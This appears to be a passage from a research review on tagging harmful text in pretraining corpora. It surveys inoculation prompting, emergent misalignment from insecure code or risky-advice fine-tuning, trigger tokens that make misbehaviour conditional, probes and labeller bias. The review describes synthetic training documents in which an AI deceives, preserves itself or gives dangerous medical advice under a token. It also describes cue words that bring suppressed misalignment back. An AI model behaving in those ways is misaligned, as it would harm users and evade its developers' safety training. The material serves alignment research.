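Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on 106 billion tokens takes 6 × 7.5 billion × 106 billion, or about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. The annotator uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so processing 15% of the data (16 billion tokens) takes about 1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2% of the training compute. Generating the annotations takes additional compute.

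The GPU time needed on real hardware can be much higher. Minder and colleagues needed 579 GPU-hours to classify the pool of 1.15 trillion tokens from which they drew their corpus. Writing 51.4 million reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, about twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model. One reason is that the GPUs ran at 5% to 15% of their theoretical speed when generating text, compared with about 40% in training.

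Writing the reflections takes less computation relative to training as models grow, because a developer can reuse the same reflections. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same text would take roughly ten times as much computation, so writing the reflections would take about a fifth as much as training.

#### Errors in labels and in prose

Commentary can limit the damage when a classifier flags harmless text. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that their classifier had given the worst score. Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included source code, chemical safety sheets and domain registration records. A tag would mark all of these as harmful, but a model that writes a reflection rereads the document and can treat a safety sheet as harmless. Neither method helps with harmful text that the classifier misses,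 because that text gets no tag and gets a reflection only if it falls into the harmless sample.

Prose also introduces its own errors. Common faults in the reflections included summarising the text without judging it, and noting a problem without citing the principle it violates. Some opened with phrases general enough to fit any topic, losing the specificity that is prose's main advantage over a tag.

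Detailed feedback can also mislead when its criteria are poorly chosen. Cui and colleagues trained a model on code paired with critiques based on general writing quality. The model's score rose from 35.7 to 45.9 on one programming benchmark but fell from 49.6 to 47.5 on another. They attribute the fall to criteria that ignore whether code is correct or efficient.

Checking prose is harder than checking a yes/no label, because a reviewer has to assess its relevance, reasoning and tone as well as its verdict. Minder and colleagues used another language model to judge the reflections. In a test on 5,000 documents, it accepted 95% of the reflections written by the generator they chose, and about 91% of those written about the most harmful documents. But the judge's decisions on whether to accept a reflection had matched those of human reviewers only about 80% of the time, so the true error rate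 could be quite different.

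## Does a tag's prior meaning change what the model learns under it?

In fine-tuning, a tag's prior meaning can make a large difference. Several experiments keep the bad training examples the same and vary only the label in front of them. Labels that describe the bad behaviour usually stop it from spreading, while irrelevant labels tend to work less well or not at all. This looks like the opposite of the hashed-address result, in which random strings worked as well as real names. The most likely reason is that a pretraining corpus contains text with many different tags, whereas in most of these experiments every bad example carries the same label and there are no other labels to contrast it with.

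The experiments use fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains on a small set of examples, or midtraining, in which a pretrained model trains on selected documents before its developers turn it into an assistant. None of them tags a pretraining corpus.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Fine-tuning data often teaches a model both useful and harmful behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a request for the harmful behaviour before the training examples and remove it after training. The model then shows that behaviour much less than if it had trained on the same examples without the request.

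The demonstration of the method used harmless traits. The training data was school maths problems with answers in Spanish, written all in capital letters. When a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on this data with a request for Spanish, it answered new questions in English capitals 75% of the time, although no training example showed that combination. When it was trained with a request for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation 96% of the time. The test prompt in both cases told the model to be concise. Without that instruction, the figures were 35% and 100%.

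Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The loss function shows why. At each position, training raises the score of the correct next token with a strength proportional to

1 − p(correct token | context)

Suppose the model gives the next Spanish word a probability of 2% under a neutral prompt and 90% after a request for Spanish. Training pushes the model towards that word with a strength of one minus its probability, so the push starts at 0.98 without the request and 0.10 with it. Putting a random string in front of the example instead leaves both the probability and the push about where they were under the neutral prompt. On this account, a label works because of what it already makes the model expect.

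### Which wordings worked

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws under four different prompts, then removed the prompts and asked it open-ended questions.

| Prompt in training | Content | Reduced broad misalignment? |
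|---|---|---|
| General | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | yes |
| Specific | A coding model whose code "often has a subtle error of some sort" | yes |
| Placebo | A coding model that notices "users often ask you to write code" | no |
| Trigger | The word TRIGGER between symbols | no |

The specific prompt and the placebo begin and end with the same sentences, so their overall style can't explain why only one of them worked. The model still wrote insecure code after the general prompt was removed, so that prompt didn't simply block learning.

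*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports the finding with three 6.9-billion-parameter models. In its experiments, prompts that strongly elicit the bad behaviour cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%. Prompts that elicit the behaviour also did better than placebos.

However, a label's dictionary meaning is only a rough guide to its effect. "You are malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1, while "You are evil" did much less. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 trained on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. It then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A label about hating owls prevented this increase, but a label about loving birds didn't. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards owls.

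#### Giving a name a meaning first

A label can also get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught the Qwen model to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then trained it only on German answers, under one of three prompts, and checked which language it used under the Bob prompt.

When the second round used "You are a helpful assistant", the model spoke German even as Bob, but it kept speaking Spanish as Bob when that round used "You are Alice" or a plain instruction to speak German. When the researchers skipped the first round, training under "You are Alice" no longer confined German to that prompt. The comparison isn't perfect, because skipping that round also meant the model had no habit of speaking Spanish as Bob. But that habit alone was not enough to keep the model from speaking German as Bob, since it didn't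 survive training under the "helpful assistant" prompt.

Names with taught meanings were less reliable than ordinary words. In a variant, the model first learned to associate Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish, then trained on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did, but "You are Alice" suppressed capitals much less than a direct request for capitals did.

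### Teaching a model what a new token means

A reserved token starts out with no meaning, so the wording results suggest that it would make a poor label for inoculation. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a new token a meaning before using it as a label. (Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, do this by training only the token's own embeddings in a frozen model.) The main experiment had four stages:

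1. A base model with 120 billion parameters, from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, read 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about a "quarantine" token, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text.
2. The model learned to act as an assistant from 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which contained the token.
3. The researchers fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Each conversation began with one of 64 short system prompts that contained the token.
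4. They tested the model without the token, under the prompt "You are an AI assistant."

Most of the documents describe an AI system that behaves badly while the token is active and well otherwise. In one, a user describes jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest, ibuprofen and ice. According to a note, the AI would send the user to urgent care outside this mode. Other documents cover deception, self-preservation and help for malicious users. The researchers kept the ordinary word "quarantine" out of the documents so the model could learn about the token only from how they used it.

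They also masked the token in the loss. A version without the mask was markedly less safe, and they could not explain why.

#### Results and controls

After fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 21% of new questions about medicine, money and sports, compared with 49% for a matching model not trained on the documents. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

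One control model was trained on the same advice under the same 64 prompts, but not on the documents, and it had no reserved entry for the token. Its tokeniser split the token's name into ordinary pieces, presumably including the English word "quarantine". This model was no safer than one fine-tuned without a system prompt, so the prompts and the word's ordinary meaning were not enough to make it safer. Because the control lacked both the documents and the reserved entry, it does not separate their effects. A model with the reserved entry but without the documents would show whether a blank token has any effect of its own.

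O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of the documents' content separately, using three further models whose documents described harmless effects of the token. In one set, the AI relates every question to baking while the token is active, and in another it relates every question to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the third, the AI behaves well with or without the token. The table shows how much misalignment fell, on average, compared with models without any documents.

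| Documents about the token | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Baking, the bridge or no change | 9.3 points | 13.3 points |

Documents about unsafe behaviour worked better than the harmless ones, particularly on questions like those in the fine-tuning data. But the harmless documents still reduced broader misalignment about two thirds as much. A large part of that effect therefore doesn't depend on the token standing for anything harmful. It might come from having any familiar token that marks the bad examples, or from training on many documents about an AI whose behaviour depends on context, but O'Brien and colleagues could not tell which.

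With the token in the prompt, every model became about as misaligned as the control without documents, including those trained on documents about baking or the bridge. Fine-tuning alone was enough to link the bad behaviour to the token. The documents did change how far the behaviour spread to prompts without the token.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned another model without special documents, under paraphrases of a plain request for harmful advice. It gave less risky advice than any model that had learned the token, and its broader misalignment was about the same. Teaching the model what the token meant took 300 million tokens of text, and the token then worked, at best, as well as an English sentence.

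The meaning of the token mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the model receives rewards for its own answers instead of examples to copy. The researchers rewarded harmful advice, and without any countermeasure misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The model that had read about all three kinds of unsafe behaviour stayed well behaved without the token in every run, whereas the models that had read the three sets of harmless documents misbehaved without it. This result may be partly due to luck, because when the researchers repeated the midtraining with a fresh sample of documents of the same total length, the new model misbehaved far more without the token.

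#### Other model sizes and amounts of text

The method did not transfer well to other models in the same family. It had no consistent benefit in the 30-billion-parameter model. In the 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but hardly reduced risky advice, and documents about harmless subjects worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help at the other sizes. So the evidence that the token's meaning matters comes from one model size.

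More documents did not always help either. In separate runs, 10 million tokens of documents had little effect, 300 million brought risky advice down to 26%, and 1.8 billion left it at 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model trained on too many examples of bad behaviour starts to learn the behaviour and overlook the condition attached to it.

### Cues that resemble the label

O'Brien and colleagues added a few words to the usual test prompt to check whether the model had tied its bad behaviour to the token alone. If it had, no ordinary word should bring the behaviour back.

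| Prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, ending "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, ending "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, ending "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The English word "quarantine" undid nearly all the improvement. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts had produced the same low rates, 0% and 2%, so the words don't cause bad behaviour by themselves.

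The documents never used the English word "quarantine", and the fine-tuning prompts contained only the token. One explanation is that the model had learned a meaning for the token close to that of the English word. After reinforcement learning, some models described their own state as "quarantined" when the token was in the prompt. But the cues also copy the form of the training prompts, several of which place the assistant in a particular "mode". Testing a cue with an unrelated word, such as "holiday mode", would show how much of the effect comes from the form alone.

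Other tests suggest that a prompt's meaning had a limited effect on the models, and that the presence of the token, or of something like it, mattered more than whether the prompt affirmed or denied quarantine mode. O'Brien and colleagues used the token in a prompt telling the models from the reinforcement learning experiment that they were not in quarantine mode. Of the models from three training runs, one was still misaligned on both sets of test questions, one was less misaligned mainly on the broader questions, and one was less misaligned on both. The prompt didn't eliminate misalignment in any of them. Synonyms also often brought the behaviour back, although the strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

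Tan and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4.1. After they inoculated the model against emergent misalignment from insecure code, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model showed notable misalignment only when a test prompt resembled those requests.

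*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation for these failures. The suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when the model's internal state under a test prompt was closer to its state under the training prompt. This closeness predicted the behaviour's return better than the prompts' similarity in wording, or in meaning as measured by a separate text-comparison model. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it fits the negation results, since "in quarantine mode" and "not in quarantine mode" could easily produce similar states.

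### Whether any fixed prompt would do

All these experiments train the model under one kind of prompt and test it under another. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this change can by itself suppress the trained behaviour. If every training example opens with the same sentence, the model may learn to show the behaviour only when it sees that sentence. Removing the sentence at test time would then make the training look less effective, whatever the sentence was about.

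A fixed prompt of this kind should suppress everything the model learned under it, wanted or unwanted, while inoculation should suppress only what the label describes. Riché and Warncke therefore repeated seven published experiments and added irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In five of the experiments, irrelevant prompts suppressed at least some of what the model had learned. One experiment was inconclusive. In the one with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts unexpectedly made the model show the traits more.

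They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, often thousands, so that the model couldn't rely on fixed wording. This often restored the wanted behaviour that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but it usually restored much of the unwanted behaviour too. Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation had therefore come from repeating the same words.

Riché and Warncke's results weaken the wording test described above. Tan and colleagues tried only two irrelevant prompts on insecure code, and in Riché and Warncke's version of that experiment, one irrelevant prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while a prompt describing general misalignment failed. However, Riché and Warncke used models weaker than GPT-4.1, and each result comes from a single training run.

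They also point out that a label can suppress behaviour for an uninteresting reason. If the label describes exactly what the examples show, the model may already give the training answers a high probability p. The push of 1 − p is then small for everything in the data, including the parts a developer wants the model to learn.

Fixed prompts can't explain all the evidence. When a model learns to write in capitals but not in Spanish from the same answers, the label has separated two traits that always occurred together. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, some versions of the risky advice were in German, verse or Shakespearean English, and these styles carried over to prompts without the token far more than the misalignment did. The control with the same 64 prompts is also evidence against a purely fixed-prompt explanation, because those prompts had no effect without the documents and the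 reserved entry. Riché and Warncke themselves conclude that when inoculation prompting works well, it does so mainly through the prompt's meaning.

### Why random strings can still work in pretraining

A label that appears on every training example carries no information about the examples. A model that gives bad advice only under the label predicts the training data as well as one that gives it under every prompt, so the data doesn't favor either. What the model learns then depends on what it already associates with the label. If the label already makes bad advice likely, training has little else to change, but it has more to change if the label is meaningless.

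When the training data also contains clean examples without the label, a model that always gives bad advice predicts those examples badly, and only a model that responds to the label fits all the data. The label no longer needs any prior meaning, because the model can learn one from the contrast between labeled and unlabeled examples.

Tan and colleagues used the word TRIGGER in two experiments. As a system prompt on every insecure example, it did nothing to contain emergent misalignment. In the other experiment, they put it in the user's message in 6,000 examples of insecure code and left it out of 6,000 examples of secure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and acceptable ones when it was absent. The position of the string also differed between the experiments, and the secure code taught good behaviour directly, but the model still learned to change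 its behaviour in response to a string with no useful meaning.

Contrast also helps when the label has a clear meaning. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one and 5% were clean, showing only the wanted trait. Standard inoculation puts the same request for the unwanted trait before every example. Their version puts the clean examples under various other prompts, including some that negate the request, and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training data. In all six setups, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Repeating the clean examples under the original request helped less, so the benefit didn't come from repetition alone.

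Most pretraining schemes for harmfulness tags include this contrast. If a labeller flags 4% of documents, the model sees the other 96% without the harmful tag. Hashed web addresses provide even more contrast, since they divide the corpus into many thousands of groups. Pretraining also gives the model far longer to learn the differences. Gao and colleagues trained on 160 billion tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on risky advice for about 60 steps. Prior meaning should therefore matter most when a developer introduces a tag late, trains on it briefly or has few clean examples to compare with the tagged ones.

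The two lines of research also differ in how a model should behave without its tag. Gao and colleagues wanted useful learning to carry over to untagged prompts, while inoculation is meant to stop one kind of behaviour from carrying over. A harmfulness tag has to do both, but the hashed-address experiment tested only whether useful learning carries over.

Contrast works only if the untagged examples are clean. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put some bad examples under the ordinary prompts, the unwanted trait spread substantially more. Putting clean examples under the request for bad behaviour did comparatively little harm. If the same holds in pretraining, harmful documents that a labeller misses would weaken a tag more than harmless documents that it flags by mistake.

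## Which concept of harm does a tag end up naming?

A reserved token comes to stand for whatever distinguishes flagged text from the rest, which may be harm but may also be a topic, a writing style or the labeller's mistakes. A plain-language tag also carries the meaning its words have elsewhere in the corpus, which can match the labeller's concept of harm or conflict with it.

### What the training objective rewards

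Write out Bayes' rule for a text x with the tag, and divide it by the same rule for x without the tag:

p(x | tag) / p(x | no tag) = [p(tag | x) / p(no tag | x)] × [p(no tag) / p(tag)]

The last factor is the same for every text, so how much the tag raises or lowers a text's probability depends only on p(tag | x), the probability that the labeller flags the text. The text's harmfulness matters only as far as it influences the labeller.

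A real model sees a limited sample of labelled text, and several concepts can fit the same labels. Suppose that most flagged passages are hateful, concern ethnic conflict, contain insults and come from a handful of forums. The tag could then come to stand for any of these, or for a mixture:

- **Harm itself.** The tag applies to text that would hurt someone, however it is worded.
- **A sensitive topic.** The tag also applies to a historian's account of a massacre.
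- **An offensive style.** The tag applies to friendly swearing but not to polite contempt.
- **A source.** The tag applies to anything that reads like a post from those forums, including a recipe.
- **The labeller's threshold.** On the 0-to-5 scale described earlier, stereotypes score 3 and probably stay untagged. The tag then means something like "worse than a stereotype".

A model tends to associate a tag with whichever property helps prediction earliest in training. Insults are probably easier for it to detect than an intention to hurt, so superficial properties have an early advantage. They lose that advantage only if the corpus contains enough text in which they don't match the tags, such as untagged history books and tagged polite abuse.

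With a descriptive tag, the model also learns from how other people use the words. If the tag is "This is a toxic post", arguments about toxic posts elsewhere in the corpus could help the model apply the tag to a kind of abuse that the labeller rarely flagged. They could also make the tag's meaning differ from what the labeller flagged, for example if forum users call any political disagreement toxic. With enough tagged text, the labels should determine the tag's meaning, for the reasons given in the section on hashed addresses, but nobody knows how much is enough.

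### When a third of the tagged text is harmless

Suppose that 4% of a corpus is harmful, and that the labeller flags 90% of harmful documents and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 documents, 400 are harmful and the labeller flags 360 of them. It also flags 192 of the 9,600 harmless documents, so 65% of the 552 tagged documents are harmful. If only 1% of the corpus were harmful, that share would fall to 31%.

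The tag can still work well if the false alarms are random. A harmful document is then 45 times as likely to carry the tag as a harmless one (90% against 2%), and nothing else about a document predicts the tag, so the errors weaken the signal without changing what the tag stands for.

Errors that cluster in one kind of document change the concept of harm that a tag names. For example, documents in a particular dialect might make up 2% of all documents and be no more harmful than the others, but account for half of all false alarms.

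| Documents | Number | Tagged, errors spread evenly | Tagged, errors clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the dialect | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | 192 | 4 | 96 |
| Harmful, elsewhere | 392 | 353 | 353 |
| Harmless, elsewhere | 9,408 | 188 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 552 | 552 |

The labeller still catches 90% of harmful documents, and 65% of tagged documents are still harmful, so a developer who checks only these two figures won't notice a difference. But a perfect learner now gives a harmless document in the dialect a 50% chance of carrying the tag, compared with 1% for one elsewhere. Within the dialect, a harmful document is only 1.8 times as likely as a harmless one to be tagged.

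The dialect also makes up 19% of tagged text and 1% of untagged text. Steering the model away from the tag would therefore make it use the dialect about half as often as the dialect appears in the corpus. If the errors instead cluster on a topic, such as the history of persecution, the model learns to avoid that topic.

### The errors that labellers make

The best current figures come from *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), which tested five openly available harm-detection systems on short sentences in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds such systems, but they tested none of their own. Some of the sentences are harmless but resemble harmful ones. These include mentions of minority groups, replies that quote hate to condemn it, friendly profanity and, in English, slurs that a group has reclaimed. The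 others express hate implicitly, without slurs, profanity or open insults.

The table gives the English results, and its last column measures how well each system separates hateful sentences from harmless ones. For most systems this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The word list and the human annotators label sentences without scoring them, so their figure is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

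| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |
| Individual human annotators | | | 0.99 |

These sentences are deliberately hard, so the percentages don't estimate error rates on ordinary web pages. The last three systems are also designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The results are most useful for showing which kinds of sentence the systems get wrong. The smaller Qwen3Guard, for instance, flagged about 65% of replies that condemn hate and 52% of reclaimed slurs. Such a labeller would probably also flag the history book from the earlier example, which quotes the insult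 about the valley.

Better labellers reduce the problem more in some languages than in others. Averaged over nine of the languages, separation rose from 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the two larger systems. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three systems. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. If its labels were used to tag a multilingual corpus, the tag would partly stand for harm expressed in well-resourced languages.

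#### Dialect

The dialect problem is best documented for African American English. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in this dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Annotators called fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

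In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters that developers use on pretraining data. They ran the filters on web pages that a classifier had identified as either African American English or the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters, including those for toxicity, were more likely to remove the African American English. Other filters judge quality or identify the language, so the result isn't only about harm.

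The comparison may also be flawed because many of its pages may not be in the dialect. It used pages that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, but native speakers who checked such pages in another web corpus found features of the dialect in less than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a good filter should remove. The true bias against the dialect could therefore be smaller or larger than the test suggests.

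African American English is also much rarer than the dialect in the worked example. Deas and colleagues found it in no more than 0.18% of documents in any corpus they examined. A labeller could flag every page written in African American English and barely change its overall accuracy, so the bias would be even easier to overlook.

Filters can also wrongly flag text about vulnerable groups as harmful. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data. Tagging would keep the wrongly flagged text in the corpus but label it harmful, so the model could learn to treat mentions of those groups as a sign of harm.

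### Random strings that came to mark reliability

The superficial candidates have an advantage, but an opaque tag can also acquire a more abstract role. The clearest evidence is the fine-tuning experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues described earlier, in which two random strings marked correct and incorrect definitions of invented aliases. Because the researchers assigned the aliases at random, the definitions under the two strings did not differ systematically in topic, style or wording. They differed only in whether they agreed with questions and answers in other documents, yet this changed how much the model learned from new definitions.

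The effect doesn't depend on earlier language training. The researchers reproduced it in a small model trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers, where it was weak but clearly statistically significant.

They also varied how closely the strings tracked correctness, which resembles adding labelling errors. When the strings carried no information, the model relied only on whether the definitions agreed with the answers. When the strings were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on correctness, absorbing incorrect definitions under the reliable string more than correct ones under the unreliable string. A harmfulness tag with few errors might likewise affect how a model treats harmless text that the labeller flagged by mistake.

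The strings may have come to mean "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this interpretation insightful but not a full explanation, because it wouldn't have led them to predict the result. A small test with real words also gives it only partial support. They replaced the strings with "is" and "isn't" and skipped the stage that had taught the strings their roles. The model's answers showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements than the "isn't" statements when it was asked directly whom an alias referred to, but not when it was asked about facts such as the person's country.

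For harmfulness tags, the experiment's main limitation is that the model learned an abstract property because nothing simpler predicted the string. In a web corpus, swear words and topics predict the harmful tag quite well. The result therefore shows that a tag can stand for something as abstract as harm, but a tag in web data may come to stand for those words and topics instead.

### What a probe can show

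Researchers have also used probes to look for the concept inside the model. A linear probe scores a text by a weighted sum of the numbers h that make up the model's internal state:

score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that harmful texts score higher than harmless ones. If the probe also works on new texts, the model's state contains information that separates the two groups in a simple way.

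Sam and colleagues trained such probes on models whose pretraining introduced the safety measures at different points. The probes separated safe from unsafe web text best, by AUC, when the measures included the reserved token and began at the start of pretraining. Without the token, starting early helped only slightly. The pattern was similar in the first, middle and last layers, with the greatest separation in the last. This suggests that tagging makes a model's representations of flagged and unflagged text more distinct.

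It doesn't identify the difference. GPT-4o-mini supplied the verdicts for the probes, and its scores had also served as the reference for the project's labellers. If those scores are high for harmless text on sensitive topics, a probe that has learned the topic will look like one that has learned harm. Maini and colleagues report that one labelling model they tried but didn't adopt scored a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses as 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation.

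A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it generates text. To test that, a researcher would have to change the model's internal state along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. A failed probe is hard to interpret too. In the experiment with random strings, a probe couldn't identify which string had accompanied an alias's definition, although the strings had clearly affected how the model learned.

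#### Harm or the appearance of harm

Probes on ordinary models show how easily a classifier can learn the wrong concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious requests from everyday instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts similar to those used in training. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content with something harmless but kept the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, but 83% to 100% once the prompts were reworded. This suggests the probes had mostly learned how malicious requests are phrased. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original task.

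Models seem to represent more than a request's phrasing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with harmful ones. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

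The concept a probe learns thus depends heavily on the harmless examples in its training data. Wang and colleagues used everyday instructions, which differ from malicious requests in many ways, while Tsatsos used look-alikes, which differ mainly in harm. The concept a harmfulness tag names similarly depends on the untagged text. Most of that text is about topics like football, cooking and software, and any of several crude concepts will separate it from abuse. It is mainly the rare untagged look-alikes that narrow the tag down to harm, and those are the texts labellers are most likely to get wrong.

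#### The order of training

The order in which a model is trained on different kinds of text may affect how separately it represents them, even if the texts are the same. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial profiles of people that followed rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". They call words like "Bob" condition tokens. Like tags, these words determine what should come later, but unlike tags they are ordinary parts of the sentence.

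For some models, rule-breaking sentences made up a constant 40% of the training data. For others, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total number of rule-breaking sentences. All the models then trained only on rule-following sentences. Both groups produced almost no violations unprompted, but when a prompt triggered a rule directly, the models that had started with mostly clean text broke it less often. These models also relied more on first-layer attention to the condition token, and cutting that connection increased their violations more.

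This would suggest showing a model mostly clean text first and adding tagged text later. But Sam and colleagues' probes found the clearest separation when tagged text was there from the start. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because a later start in Sam and colleagues' experiments also meant less tagged text, whereas Bruijns and colleagues kept the total constant. Bruijns and colleagues also used tiny models and rules much simpler than any concept of harm.

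### Asking the model what the tag means

A more direct method is to ask the model what a tag means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added new words to Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter assistant, and trained only those words' embeddings. The examples for each word shared a property, such as being brief, flattering or wrong. They then asked the model what each word meant, although it had never seen a definition. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

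A model could make up a description of its own behaviour, so the researchers checked the description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. Averaged over seven properties, the new word covered 92% of the distance, a long description that another model had compiled from questionnaire answers covered 83%, and the model's first synonym covered only 25%.

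Some of the synonyms made no sense to people but still worked. For a word that stood for single-sentence answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 43 sentences to 16. So a developer who asks a model about a harmfulness tag can't judge the reply by whether it sounds right, and has to test it in a prompt.

The synonyms may also reflect a word's initial embedding rather than what the model learned in training. Hewitt and colleagues initialised the word for short answers with the embedding of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". They initialised a word for answers that overuse "like" with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". If a developer initialises a reserved token with the embedding of "toxic" and the model later describes the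 token as toxic, that description is weak evidence about the labels.

These experiments kept everything except the new embedding fixed, so the new word could only draw on concepts the model already had. Pretraining with a tag changes the whole model, and nobody has shown that a model can describe a tag it learned that way.

### Tests that tell the candidates apart

The candidate concepts imply different tag probabilities for texts in which harm, topic, style and source don't coincide. A developer can therefore compare the candidates by measuring the probability the model assigns to the tag for each such text. The table shows which texts should make the tag likely under each candidate.

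| Test text | Harm | Topic | Style | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A historian's account of a massacre | no | yes | no | no |
| "Valley people are charming, but no sensible landlord would take one" | yes | yes | no | no |
| A courteous letter that tricks a pensioner out of their savings | yes | no | no | no |
| "That was a damn good match" | no | no | yes | no |
| A bread recipe in the style of an abusive forum | no | no | no | yes |

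A tag that only tracks the labeller would match the labeller's label in every row. To tell whether a tag tracks harm or just the labeller, the developer needs people to recheck a sample of texts, and then looks at the texts where those people disagree with the labeller.

Public benchmarks of chatbot requests already include harmless text on harmful topics. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts, and OR-Bench has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Maini and colleagues used a similar set and found that their safety measures didn't make the assistant less helpful on harmless requests about controversial topics. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show when the tag becomes likely, because the test only covers when the assistant refuses.

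The implicit hate in the tests by Sabadin and colleagues is a suitable example of politely worded harm. They also propose a harder kind of pair, in which the words are identical and only the situation differs. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is sinister from an adult stranger but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise present. They know of no public collection of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

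**Kinds of harm absent from the labels.** A developer can test whether a model that learned the tag from hate and violence also finds it likely after fraud. The developer has to remove fraud from the training corpus first. If fraud stays in and the labeller doesn't tag it, the model learns that fraud is untagged, and a low tag probability shows only that it learned the labels correctly.

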